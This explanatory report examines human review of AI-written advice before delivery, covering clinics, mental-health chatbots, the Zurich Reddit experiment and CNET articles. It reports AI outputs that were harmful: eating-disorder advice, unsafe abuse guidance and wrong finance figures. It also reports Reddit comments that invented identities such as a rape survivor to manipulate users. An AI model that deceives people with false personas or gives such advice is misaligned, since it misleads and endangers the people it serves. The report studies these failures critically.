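# Human review of AI-generated advice before it reaches people: what it catches and what it misses

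## What is human review before delivery?

Human review before delivery means that a person reads what a language model has written and decides what to do with it before the intended recipient sees it. A language model is a program that writes text in response to text, like the one ChatGPT runs on. Staff at some clinics review the model's answers to patients, some publishers review its articles, and some researchers review the messages they send to study volunteers. The reviewer is the person who reads the text, and the draft is the text as they first receive it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and decides who reads what and how closely. The recipient gets the advice and may act on it.

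Human review happens before delivery only if the reviewer decides before the recipient can see the text. After that, the reviewer can correct the text or apologise, but can't prevent the recipient from seeing it. *GUIDE-LLM* (2026), by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, is a checklist for behavioural scientists reporting studies that use language models, and it includes an item on whether humans checked outputs before participants saw them. Two studies from November 2026 differ on this point. For *Can AI Help Explain AI* (2026), the researchers generated written explanations of charts in advance and checked them, and the participants never interacted with the model. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), which is about how people perceive gender in chatbots, participants chatted with commercial models, and software displayed each reply without a researcher checking it first.

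### From draft to recipient

Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. According to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, software suggests a reply to each question, and a team that includes nurses, clinical officers and helpdesk agents reviews every suggestion before it goes out.

Suppose a pregnant woman writes "my baby is not playing". In Kenya this means that she has stopped feeling the fetus move. Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is transforming maternal health care with AI*, an interview about the service, gives the phrase as one that an AI agent without local training often takes for a question about a newborn's development. So the draft might be a friendly note on the age at which infants start to play. The reviewer now has a choice:

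- Approve the draft. It goes out unchanged, and the woman reads reassurance about the wrong problem.
- Edit it, for instance by cutting the part about play and telling her to go to a clinic today.
- Block it. Somebody must then write a new reply, or she gets none.
- Escalate, which means passing the case to someone with more expertise or authority.

The draft in this example contains no false statement, but it is dangerous, and only a reader who sees the question and knows how Kenyan mothers talk can tell. Blocking the draft is not automatically safe, because receiving no answer could hurt this woman as much as receiving the wrong one.

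PROMPTS also escalates some cases before a reviewer sees a draft. When an incoming message contains a danger sign such as heavy bleeding, the software moves it up the queue to a human agent, who usually calls the mother and may refer her to a clinic or a counsellor. The operator has since allowed more automated replies, after becoming confident that the model did at least as well as a person, and now relies on audits and periodic reviews.

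### Safeguards at other moments

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the mental-health app Woebot that used several of the alternatives at once. The researchers randomly assigned 160 American adults to two weeks with either a scripted version of the app or one in which a language model wrote some of the text. All the authors worked for the company that makes Woebot.

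The first step was testing before release. Testers played 42 invented personas, each with a history, a mood and a set of negative thoughts, and did not see the model break any of the rules the company had set for it. This kind of testing takes little work compared with reading every message, but it covers only the situations testers think of, and real users bring others.

During the trial, the app relied on automatic filters. One classifier screened participants' messages for signs that they meant to harm themselves or others, and kept those messages from reaching the model. Another caught off-topic input. Software then checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before sending it. Like a human reviewer, an output filter checks the draft before the recipient sees it, and it isn't subject to fatigue. But it can only detect what somebody has specified or trained it to recognise.

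Nobody on the team read the replies as a body until the trial was over. Two members then read all 2,207 and coded each against the rules, which prohibited medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. They found no failures. This retrospective review gave the company good evidence of how its guardrails had performed, but it came too late to change anything a participant had read. The team also noted four replies that broke no rule but were still undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth, to someone who had said only that they felt hungover, included the line that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A human reviewer would probably have cut that line, but it passed every filter because no rule forbade it.

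Live monitoring differs from review before delivery because messages go out without waiting for a person to check them. The two are easy to confuse, since people do read the messages while the study is running. *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 26 women with eating disorders used a chatbot named WellnessBot for ten days. Two of the researchers monitored the conversations every day but did not review replies before they were sent. The researchers had decided to step in only if the chatbot produced something life-threatening or encouraged self-harm, which it never did. They deliberately left other bad replies alone to see how participants would respond, and disclosed them in interviews afterwards. Some of these replies praised women for restricting what they ate or steered them towards low-calorie food. The chatbot also recommended "extreme hunger"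 as a coping strategy, although it is something that some people suffer after severe restriction.

*Fitting the Message to the Moment* (Rao, Taj and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up with a milder risk. For a week, a model adapted expert-written stress exercises to eight students' calendars. The researchers read all incoming and outgoing messages daily and were ready to follow up, but never needed to. The study was too small and short to show how often follow-up would be needed.

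Monitoring can be stricter than this. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* summarises a 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot by Heinz and colleagues. Trained staff reviewed every reply after it was sent and contacted the participant whenever one was inappropriate. They made 13 such corrections and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns. A correction works if it arrives before the recipient has acted. It is reasonable to hope for that with a poor suggestion about sleep, but much less so with bad advice about a drug dose.

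### Why live chat rarely allows it

The most obvious obstacle is time. WellnessBot took 32.3 seconds on average to reply, and long response times were the one major complaint when other researchers tested it beforehand, so Choi and colleagues moved part of the work to a faster model. A reviewer would have to read the user's message, enough of the history to understand it, and the draft, which could easily double the wait even if the reviewer was already at the screen. The women wrote from early morning until late at night, with a peak at nine in the evening, and one user exchanged 104 pairs of messages with the chatbot in a single day. Jacaranda Health's *How Our Messages Remain Equitable and Relevant for Mums at Scale* gives night cover as one reason for using AI.

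Privacy is a less obvious obstacle to human review. Participants told Choi and colleagues that they spoke more freely to WellnessBot because no person was there to judge them. Their privacy was only partial, since they had agreed to share their chat logs with the researchers, but a reviewer who visibly delayed each reply would have spoiled much of what they liked.

When people expect to wait for a reply, as with email or text messages to a clinic, a reviewer has time to check it first. Live chat doesn't allow that time. One compromise is for the system to converse live but withhold its advice until a physician approves it.

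Mass-market assistants do not attempt to have people review replies before delivery. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company polices violent misuse of ChatGPT. Automated systems monitor all use for signs of trouble, and trained staff assess the accounts or conversations that those systems flag. The staff can ban the user, send the case for deeper investigation or, where the danger to others looks imminent and credible, notify the police. They review exchanges that have already taken place. Only software stops replies before delivery. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools may warn the user or block the model from responding.

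OpenAI has people check one kind of message before it is sent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Trained reviewers check every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. By then, ChatGPT has already replied to the person in distress. An hour is quick for an alert to a friend, but too long to wait for each reply in a chat.

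### The recipient as the last check

Without a reviewer, only the recipient reads the advice before anyone acts on it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how good a check the recipient is. They took 150 medical questions, with doctors' answers, from the health site HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody said "no" and at most two said "maybe". 56% of the answers met that standard, and the other 44% counted as low accuracy. The researchers then drew 30 answers each from the doctors' answers, the high-accuracy AI answers and the low-accuracy AI answers, and showed every participant ten at random.

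In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In another experiment, 96 people who did not know the source rated how trustworthy the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85, accurate AI answers 4.26 and inaccurate AI answers 4.06. They judged 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they would follow the inaccurate AI advice about as readily as the doctors' (3.85 against 3.68, a difference that chance could explain).

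The comparison with doctors is a little unfair to the doctors, because their forum posts were terse and sometimes garbled, and participants found them harder to understand. A more informative comparison is between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, which participants rated 0.2 points apart on a five-point scale. Lay readers barely noticed the difference in quality that the physicians saw. These results call for some caution because "low accuracy" includes answers that physicians merely doubted, the participants were imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is very old by now. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but there is no evidence in the study that lay readers would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

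The WellnessBot study removes one of these doubts, because its participants had the illness in question and were asking about their own lives. Choi and colleagues warned them at the start that the chatbot might give harmful advice and urged them to judge its replies critically, but none of the 26 participants questioned the harmful replies. Many reasoned that an AI draws on a lot of data and must therefore be reliable.

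### Measuring a reviewer

Four numbers describe how well review works. Prevalence is the share of drafts that are harmful or wrong before review. The catch rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of those bad drafts that the reviewer blocks or corrects. The miss rate is the share of bad drafts that the reviewer lets through, or one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable drafts that the reviewer blocks.

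In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, 20 of which are harmful (a prevalence of 2%). The reviewer has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The same arithmetic applies to any review of this kind.

| | Stopped | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Acceptable drafts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All drafts | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

With review, 6 of the 937 texts that recipients get are harmful, or 0.64%, compared with 2% without it. However, 49 good answers arrive late or never. These make up more than three quarters of the drafts the reviewer stops, even though the reviewer wrongly stops only one acceptable draft in twenty, because acceptable drafts are so much more common than harmful ones.

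As models improve, a larger share of the drafts a reviewer blocks are harmless. If only 20 drafts in 10,000 are harmful, the same reviewer stops 14 and misses 6, but also blocks 499 harmless ones. Only about one blocked draft in 37 is harmful.

The prevalence of bad drafts is hard to know because someone has to find them to count them. The 106 people with access to Therabot sent about 260 messages each, or some 27,000 in all. If each message drew one reply, the 13 corrections work out to roughly one inappropriate reply in 2,000. The true rate may be higher, because this count leaves out any that the staff overlooked. An operator can't calculate its catch rate from its own log of blocked drafts, because the log also leaves out the bad drafts that reviewers missed. To measure the rate, it needs to give reviewers drafts whose faults are already known, without telling them which drafts those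 are.

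## What do reviewers check for?

Reviewers usually look for five kinds of fault: danger to someone's health or safety, poor hygiene, unethical content, factual errors, and advice that doesn't suit the recipient. It is hard to turn this list into instructions that two people would apply in the same way.

### The usual criteria

A draft is unsafe if someone who follows it could get hurt or fall ill. WellnessBot's suggestion of extreme hunger as a coping strategy is easy to recognize as unsafe, because the advice itself is dangerous. A danger is harder to spot when it comes from something the draft leaves out. Suppose a woman asks how to remove spyware that her partner has put on her phone. Correct instructions could still put her at risk, because he may notice that he can no longer watch her and become violent.

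Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, rated 268 chatbot answers to questions about this kind of abuse. The answers came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and from Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for abuse survivors. The researchers noted 80 cases in which an answer failed to warn that a change could provoke the abuser. The most common wrong advice, to use a VPN (which hides a user's internet address) against problems it can't solve, came up only 21 times. A reviewer who looks only for wrong statements would therefore approve many drafts that are unsafe because they leave out a warning.

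Reviewers check hygiene advice on food handling, infection and cleaning. In *Heat-stable Toxins from Bacillus cereus and Staphylococcus aureus*, written for Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety, Chong (2022) advises covering a cut hand with a waterproof dressing, so a draft that tells a cook to leave the cut uncovered needs correcting. A cleaning tip that combines bleach with an acidic cleaner is more dangerous, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

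Ethical faults often harm someone other than the recipient. If a draft suggests inventing a job reference, for example, a user who follows it will deceive an employer. Questions about which spyware works on a recent iPhone raise privacy concerns, and Prakash and colleagues found that all four models would help with some such questions. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of them. Three of the models also suggested jamming or faking GPS signals to escape tracking, although jamming is illegal in the United States. Aimee added that the user should check local laws, but a disclaimer doesn't make the suggestion a good one. Advice that seems cautious can also stigmatize someone, as when a draft tells a family to keep separate plates for a relative with HIV. The virus doesn't spread through dishes, so the advice humiliates the relative without protecting anyone.

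To check facts, a reviewer needs a source more reliable than memory. Prakash and colleagues agreed on trusted sources for each answer, about three on average, then rated the answer against them. They mostly used organisations that support survivors, but for questions about a particular spyware product they used its maker's documentation.

Advice can also be true in general but wrong for the person who asked. On 19 occasions the models recommended securing the home wifi when the abuser evidently lived in the home or already had spyware on the device. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 survivors whether they could act on the advice, rather than judging this themselves, because none of the researchers had been in that position. Some survivors found the answers far too long, too technical or too expensive to follow. Most reviewers who have never lived in the recipient's circumstances are similarly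 limited in judging whether the recipient can act on the advice.

### Rice left out overnight

For example, someone might ask an AI at bedtime what to do with a large pot of cooked rice. The AI's draft answer is to leave it on the stove with the lid on, then fry it the next day until it is steaming hot, on the grounds that the heat will kill any bacteria.

This advice could make someone ill, though it looks harmless and even careful because food agencies do tell people to reheat rice thoroughly. Uncooked rice often contains *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium whose spores survive cooking. According to HealthyWA's *Safe cooling of cooked rice*, a Western Australian government page, the spores can germinate if the rice stays between 5 °C and 60 °C for a long time, and the bacteria then produce a toxin that causes vomiting. Reheating does not destroy the toxin. The rice also looks, smells and tastes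 normal, so the recipient has no way to catch the mistake.

Cooking helps these bacteria because, as Chong explains, the heat prompts the spores to germinate and kills the microbes that would have competed with them. Destroying the spores takes about three minutes at 121 °C, which is hotter than boiling water. Small amounts of the bacterium don't always make people ill, so a reviewer may have eaten rice like this for years without trouble and see no reason to look it up.

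The UK Food Standards Agency's *Safe Method* sheet for rice allows food businesses one hour to chill the rice, then 24 hours in the fridge before they must throw it away. Chong allows two hours to cool food from 60 °C to 20 °C and another four to reach 4 °C. Both rule out leaving rice on the stove overnight, but they differ on rice that took ninety minutes to cool, so the operator has to pick one source and tell its reviewers which.

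### From "block anything harmful" to a usable rule

Reviewers told only to block anything harmful will disagree about whether to send the rice draft. Real instructions can be this loose. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tested models on assessing the environmental impact of products, reviewers answered yes or no to whether a response contained "any harmful, derogatory, or unethical content". A University of Zurich team screened AI-written Reddit comments for anything "harmful or unethical".

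A usable rule has a definition, a severity threshold, borderline examples, a default for doubt and a route for escalation. For a service that answers household questions, the rule on food might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | A draft is harmful if someone who follows it could get food poisoning, or if it leaves out a step they need to avoid it. |
| Severity threshold | Correct or block every such draft, even if most people who followed it would be fine. Pass advice that could only spoil the meal. |
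| Borderline examples | Pass: keeping rice hot in a rice cooker that stays on. Correct: leaving it in a cooker that is off. Pass: eating rice within a day if it was chilled within an hour. Correct: eating the same rice after three days. |
| Default for doubt | If guidance from the Food Standards Agency doesn't settle the question within five minutes, don't send the draft. |
| Escalation | Pass the case to the food-safety adviser on duty. If there is no answer within an hour, tell the recipient not to eat the food until they hear back. |

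The examples come in pairs that differ in one detail, so that a reviewer can see where the threshold is. That threshold may need to change with the audience, because vomiting is more dangerous for a baby than for a healthy adult.

The default for doubtful drafts needs the most thought. Holding back a draft about leftovers means somebody wastes a pot of rice. The same default would be dangerous for the pregnant woman in Kenya, so it would be better to phone her or send a standard message telling her to go to a clinic.

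Some teams set numerical thresholds. In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), which built a dataset of mental-health advice, a model scored every response. Researchers discarded responses that averaged below 2.5 and had the model write new ones. Trained annotators, supervised by two licensed clinical psychologists, edited those between 2.5 and 4. The psychologists reviewed the higher-scoring responses themselves. These thresholds make it clear how to handle each response, but an average may hide a low mark for one quality behind high marks for others.

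### Scoring advice against a checklist

A more exacting approach is to write a separate checklist for every question. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. For each question, one expert listed facts that a good answer should include and claims it should avoid, and another expert checked the list. Each item is worth one, two, three or five points. A response earns points for each listed fact it includes and each listed claim it avoids, and its score is the share of the available points it earns. Every checklist also has items on delivery, such as tone and length.

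One question comes from someone who destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted folder and then shredding the folder. They ask whether all this is necessary. The method is flawed because moving a file leaves traces of the original outside the folder, where recovery software may find them. The sample answer called the method "thorough" and didn't mention the flaw. It earned 24 of 43 points (55.8%).

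Meiklejohn and colleagues put each question to 18 models five times and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark all 40,500 responses. The average score was 82%, but 14% of responses scored below 65%. The researchers describe this as roughly one response in ten with potentially problematic or even harmful advice, though 14% is closer to one in seven. The share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. Some of the advice was dangerous. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser go to a shop in disguise, on the grounds that abusers rarely visit stores at midday.

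These figures don't show how common harmful drafts are, because a response can lose points for rambling or an overwrought tone. A dangerous response can also score well. If the vault answer had included two minor facts worth two points each, it would have reached 65.1% while still assuring the user that a leaky method was secure. An operator that relies on scores should therefore block any draft that contains certain errors, whatever its total.

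HelpBench also gives a reason to prefer specific items. Gemini's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 for factual items and 0.78 for delivery, where 1 would be a perfect match. Graders can agree more easily on whether an answer mentions the leftover file than on whether it goes on too long. But nobody can write a checklist for a question before it arrives, so a reviewer of incoming drafts has to apply rules for a whole topic, like the one for food, to cases that the rule writers didn't foresee.

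### Do two reviewers agree?

One way to test a rule is to have two reviewers apply it separately to the same drafts. Suppose they judge 200 drafts, with these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Reviewer A blocks | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The two reviewers agreed on 184 of the 200 drafts (92%), but of the 20 drafts that at least one of them blocked, both blocked only 4.

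Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Each reviewer here passes 94% of drafts and blocks 6%. If they did so at random, both would pass the same draft 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both would block it 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree on 88.72% of drafts without reading a word. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

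kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa can be low just because one verdict is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, is about 0.91 for the same table because it gives more credit for the 180 drafts both reviewers passed. Kappa is the more useful warning here because review is meant to find the few bad drafts, but the full table is more informative than either number.

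Detailed rules can greatly increase agreement among reviewers, although the clearest experiment concerns hate speech rather than advice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 people labelled 200 posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 among people who used their own judgement, 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. An operator that gives reviewers only a one-sentence definition of "harmful" may therefore not improve agreement.

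Specific criteria also improved labellers' agreement on toxic language in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024). In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people looked for political arguments with an unstated premise while the researchers repeatedly refined the guidelines. Their agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. The largest increase came after a rule narrowed which topics counted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the labellers were still in training.

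The abuse study comes closer to reviewing advice. Using a written codebook and their agreed sources, two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.73 on whether an answer was safe and 0.75 on whether it was complete. Their trial of accuracy was less useful because both rated all 30 answers completely accurate, so it didn't test whether they could recognise an error. In the full evaluation, between 44% and 62% of answers, depending on the model, were not completely accurate. A trial needs to include drafts with the faults that reviewers are supposed to catch.

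Even a high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right. Two reviewers who wrongly believe that frying makes old rice safe will agree about the rice draft. Experts can also disagree over what counts as an error.

### What research papers disclose

Some papers describe the review of drafts only briefly. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) examines how people want an AI assistant to offer help without being asked. In the first phase, 14 people explored an online dashboard about fatal police use of force. They believed that an AI was following along, but a researcher was watching their screens and sending help through Zoom chat. The researcher wrote some messages unaided and had GPT-4o draft others, which the researcher reviewed and edited before sending. This was practical in a live chat because each participant had a researcher's full attention for up to an hour.

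The description of the procedure doesn't include the criteria for editing, how many messages began as drafts, or how many drafts the researcher discarded. The stakes were low, since most of the help was about finding pages and reading charts. Still, one participant complained of unhelpful directions after taking "top" to mean the top of the dashboard instead of the top of the webpage. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-4o drafted that message.

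Papers can be equally brief about checks made after delivery. *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) reports in one sentence that the researchers read all the conversation logs for "potentially harmful or offensive content" and found none. That result would be more informative if the paper explained what they would have counted as harmful.

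In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI advice can make people lie, and they described their screening in enough detail for others to repeat it. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Beforehand, most of them read advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an open-source model. Two coders who did not know the experimental conditions had judged whether each text was coherent, gave clear advice and followed the writing rules, and whether it encouraged honesty or dishonesty. A text passed only if the coders' judgements matched.

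The procedure was careful, but it wasn't designed to keep harmful advice out. Half of the 80 texts had to encourage dishonesty because the researchers were testing the effect of such advice, and people who read those texts did lie more. If the paper had reported only that two independent coders checked every text, a reader might have assumed they were checking for harm.

The *GUIDE-LLM* checklist is meant to get researchers to disclose such details routinely. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, in the paper *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of 68 experts rated the proposed items, and 80 experts voted on a revised list. The 14 items that won more than two thirds of the votes became the checklist.

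Two of the items deal directly with review. Item A.2 covers what checks were done before participants saw the outputs and who did them, such as a student assistant or an expert. Item E.1 covers how people validated the outputs. Researchers describe the number of reviewers, what they knew about the subject, whether they worked independently, and whether they read everything or only a sample. They also give the criteria, explain how they settled disagreements, and report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

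Some papers already include the checklist, such as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Feuerriegel and colleagues wanted to promote transparency without prescribing methods, so the checklist doesn't set a minimum standard for review. Conversation transcripts and a discussion of ethics are optional because they fell short of the two-thirds threshold. The ethics discussion would cover safeguards such as filters and escalation. No item directly requires teams to report how many drafts reviewers blocked or the results of a test on drafts with known faults, so a team can complete all 14 items without revealing its catch rate.

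## What has passed review in practice?

Operators seldom publish the results of their reviews, so the public mostly learns about a review when the text that passed it turns out to be faulty. Three cases are documented well enough to examine: comments that University of Zurich researchers posted on Reddit, personal finance articles on the news site CNET, and a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The Reddit comments were persuasion rather than advice, since their recipients had asked for arguments against their opinions.

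### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used these awards to measure how persuasive language models are. It posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, without telling the posters, the moderators or Reddit.

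The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Their pipeline had six steps:

1. **Filter.** A model with web search discarded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023.
2. **Assign.** Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the third, the drafts came from a model that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.
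3. **Profile.** In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. **Draft.** The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. **Rank.** Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. **Post.** A "semi-automated" account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never under ten.

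The team had replied to 1,061 posts when it wrote the abstract, but analysed only the 478 that were still on the forum. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human users.

The pipeline diagram shows the winning draft going straight from the tournament to the forum, with no review step. But in the text, the researchers state that one of them reviewed "all generated comments" to keep out "harmful or unethical content". They probably meant only the winning drafts, since reviewing every draft would have meant reading 16 for each post, or almost 17,000 in all. In a note to the forum's moderators, which the CMV Mod Team (2025) made public in *META*, they wrote that they had "manually reviewed each comment posted". The delay before posting left time for this, and the term "semi-automated" suggests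 that a person was involved at some point. But the team didn't report how many people reviewed, what they would have counted as harmful, or how many drafts they edited or blocked.

The workload was light enough for careful reading. The researchers said they made 10 to 15 posts a day, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The typical comment was 226 words long, so a reviewer had at most about 3,400 words to read each day, which takes about 15 minutes. Checking facts would have taken longer, but the most notorious comments didn't need it.

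### The comments that reached the forum

Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, abused at 15 by a woman of 22, who was not especially traumatised and thought women suffer worse. Another account wrote "as a Black man" that being Black lends itself to playing the victim, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found one posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse.

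Other inventions were more ordinary. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes an account that made up a Hispanic wife and a story about how her parents, born in El Salvador and the United States, got their legal status.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common this was, using an archive of the comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They had a language model label all 1,532 comments, then checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors. In 657 comments (42.9%), the supposed author claimed an identity in the first person. This includes any claim to belong to a demographic group, hold a particular job or have had a particular experience, so most of these claims were probably much milder than the claim to be a rape survivor.

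### Did reviewers miss these comments or allow them?

It is hard to believe that the reviewers were looking for invented identities and overlooked 657 of them, or more than five a day for four months. A false claim about compound interest or food poisoning can fool a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. But the reviewers knew that software had written every draft, so any of them could tell immediately that a claim to have a wife, a childhood or a job at a shelter was false.

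The other explanation is that the criterion allowed them, and the team's instructions to the models support this. Willison quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that forbade "deception and lying about facts and real events" but added, "However, you are allowed to make up a persona". A reviewer following the same rule would have passed the assault survivor and the trauma counsellor, since both were made-up personas.

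The invented identities also seem too widespread to have come from one faulty setting. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* links them to the personalised condition. But if the three conditions were about equal in size, that condition produced only a third of the comments, too few to account for the 43% of archived comments with invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't check this directly because the archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment.

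The researchers' later reaction fits the same explanation. They defended the comments rather than apologising for any that had slipped through. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that they maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions" and repeated that a team member had reviewed each one. Their description of the criterion had also narrowed, from stopping anything "harmful or unethical" in the abstract to ensuring that comments were "not harmful" in the note to the moderators. The narrower wording makes it much easier to defend impersonating a rape survivor to win an argument.

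The evidence is less clear for comments that took extreme positions. The Decoder lists one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Atlantic mentions others that found some merit in the conspiracy theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. The moderators cite one that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The first is hard to reconcile with the claim that no comment advocated a harmful position. A reviewer may have missed it, or may have considered even a repugnant argument legitimate in a debate, since the forum requires every direct reply to dispute some part of the original post. The team released no log of its reviews, so it is also possible that nobody read some of the comments.

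The rule is a much better explanation for why the invented identities passed review than inattention by the reviewers, because a more careful reader applying the same rule would have passed the same comments. The team also had a reason to keep such a permissive rule, since it measured success in deltas and a moving personal story can help to win one. If the ranking model favoured such stories too, the tournament would have raised their share among the drafts that a reviewer saw. Willison points out that inventing experiences also undermines the comparison with human users, because it gives a debater an advantage over one who sticks to the truth.

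This problem applies to advice as well as persuasion. A health service could tell its model to write as an experienced nurse. Its reviewers, knowing this, could check the medical content of each draft and approve the false credentials every time. The 43% figure does not apply to advice, because few services that give advice encourage their models to invent a personal history.

### How the researchers, the university and Reddit responded

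The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing data collection. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content but defended the experiment. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent couldn't show how users would respond to a covert campaign. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also told users that the university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach.

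The university described the committee's role differently. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The moderators add that the team switched from its proposed values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

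An ethics committee judges only a study's plan, so it may miss problems that a reviewer can see in the model's output. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that the AI's trauma therapist persona would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk. She added that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or an abuse victim. Whoever reviewed the comments could have stopped the study or gone back to the committee on the day the first invented therapist appeared, but there is no sign that the team had a procedure for such an escalation.

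The moderators filed a complaint and published an account of the experiment on 26 April. By then, the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning. It had also told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputed the risk assessment, saying that deceiving people without their consent is not low-risk and had done harm. Within days of the moderators' post, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

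Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. A spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had since improved its tools for detecting similar activity. Its existing tools had already hidden 21 of the 34 original accounts within two weeks, so other users could not see their comments. The team's own review missed the problem because the reviewers were looking for harmful text, while Reddit was looking for accounts that broke its rules, which these did regardless of what they posted.

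### CNET's personal finance articles

CNET's articles were closer to ordinary advice. From November 2022, its personal finance team published 77 short explainers on subjects such as savings and loans, written with the help of an in-house AI tool. Editors prepared the outlines, then expanded and edited the tool's drafts. CNET told readers in a notice on the articles that an editor had thoroughly fact-checked them, so accuracy was one of the review's criteria.

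In January 2023 the technology site Futurism pointed out several errors in an article on compound interest. According to the article, $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would actually earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. The article also stated that someone with a $25,000 car loan at 4% would pay a flat $1,000 in interest every year. Borrowers normally pay interest only on what they still owe, so over five years of equal monthly payments the interest would come to about $2,600, not $5,000. A reader who trusted the article might have turned down an affordable loan.

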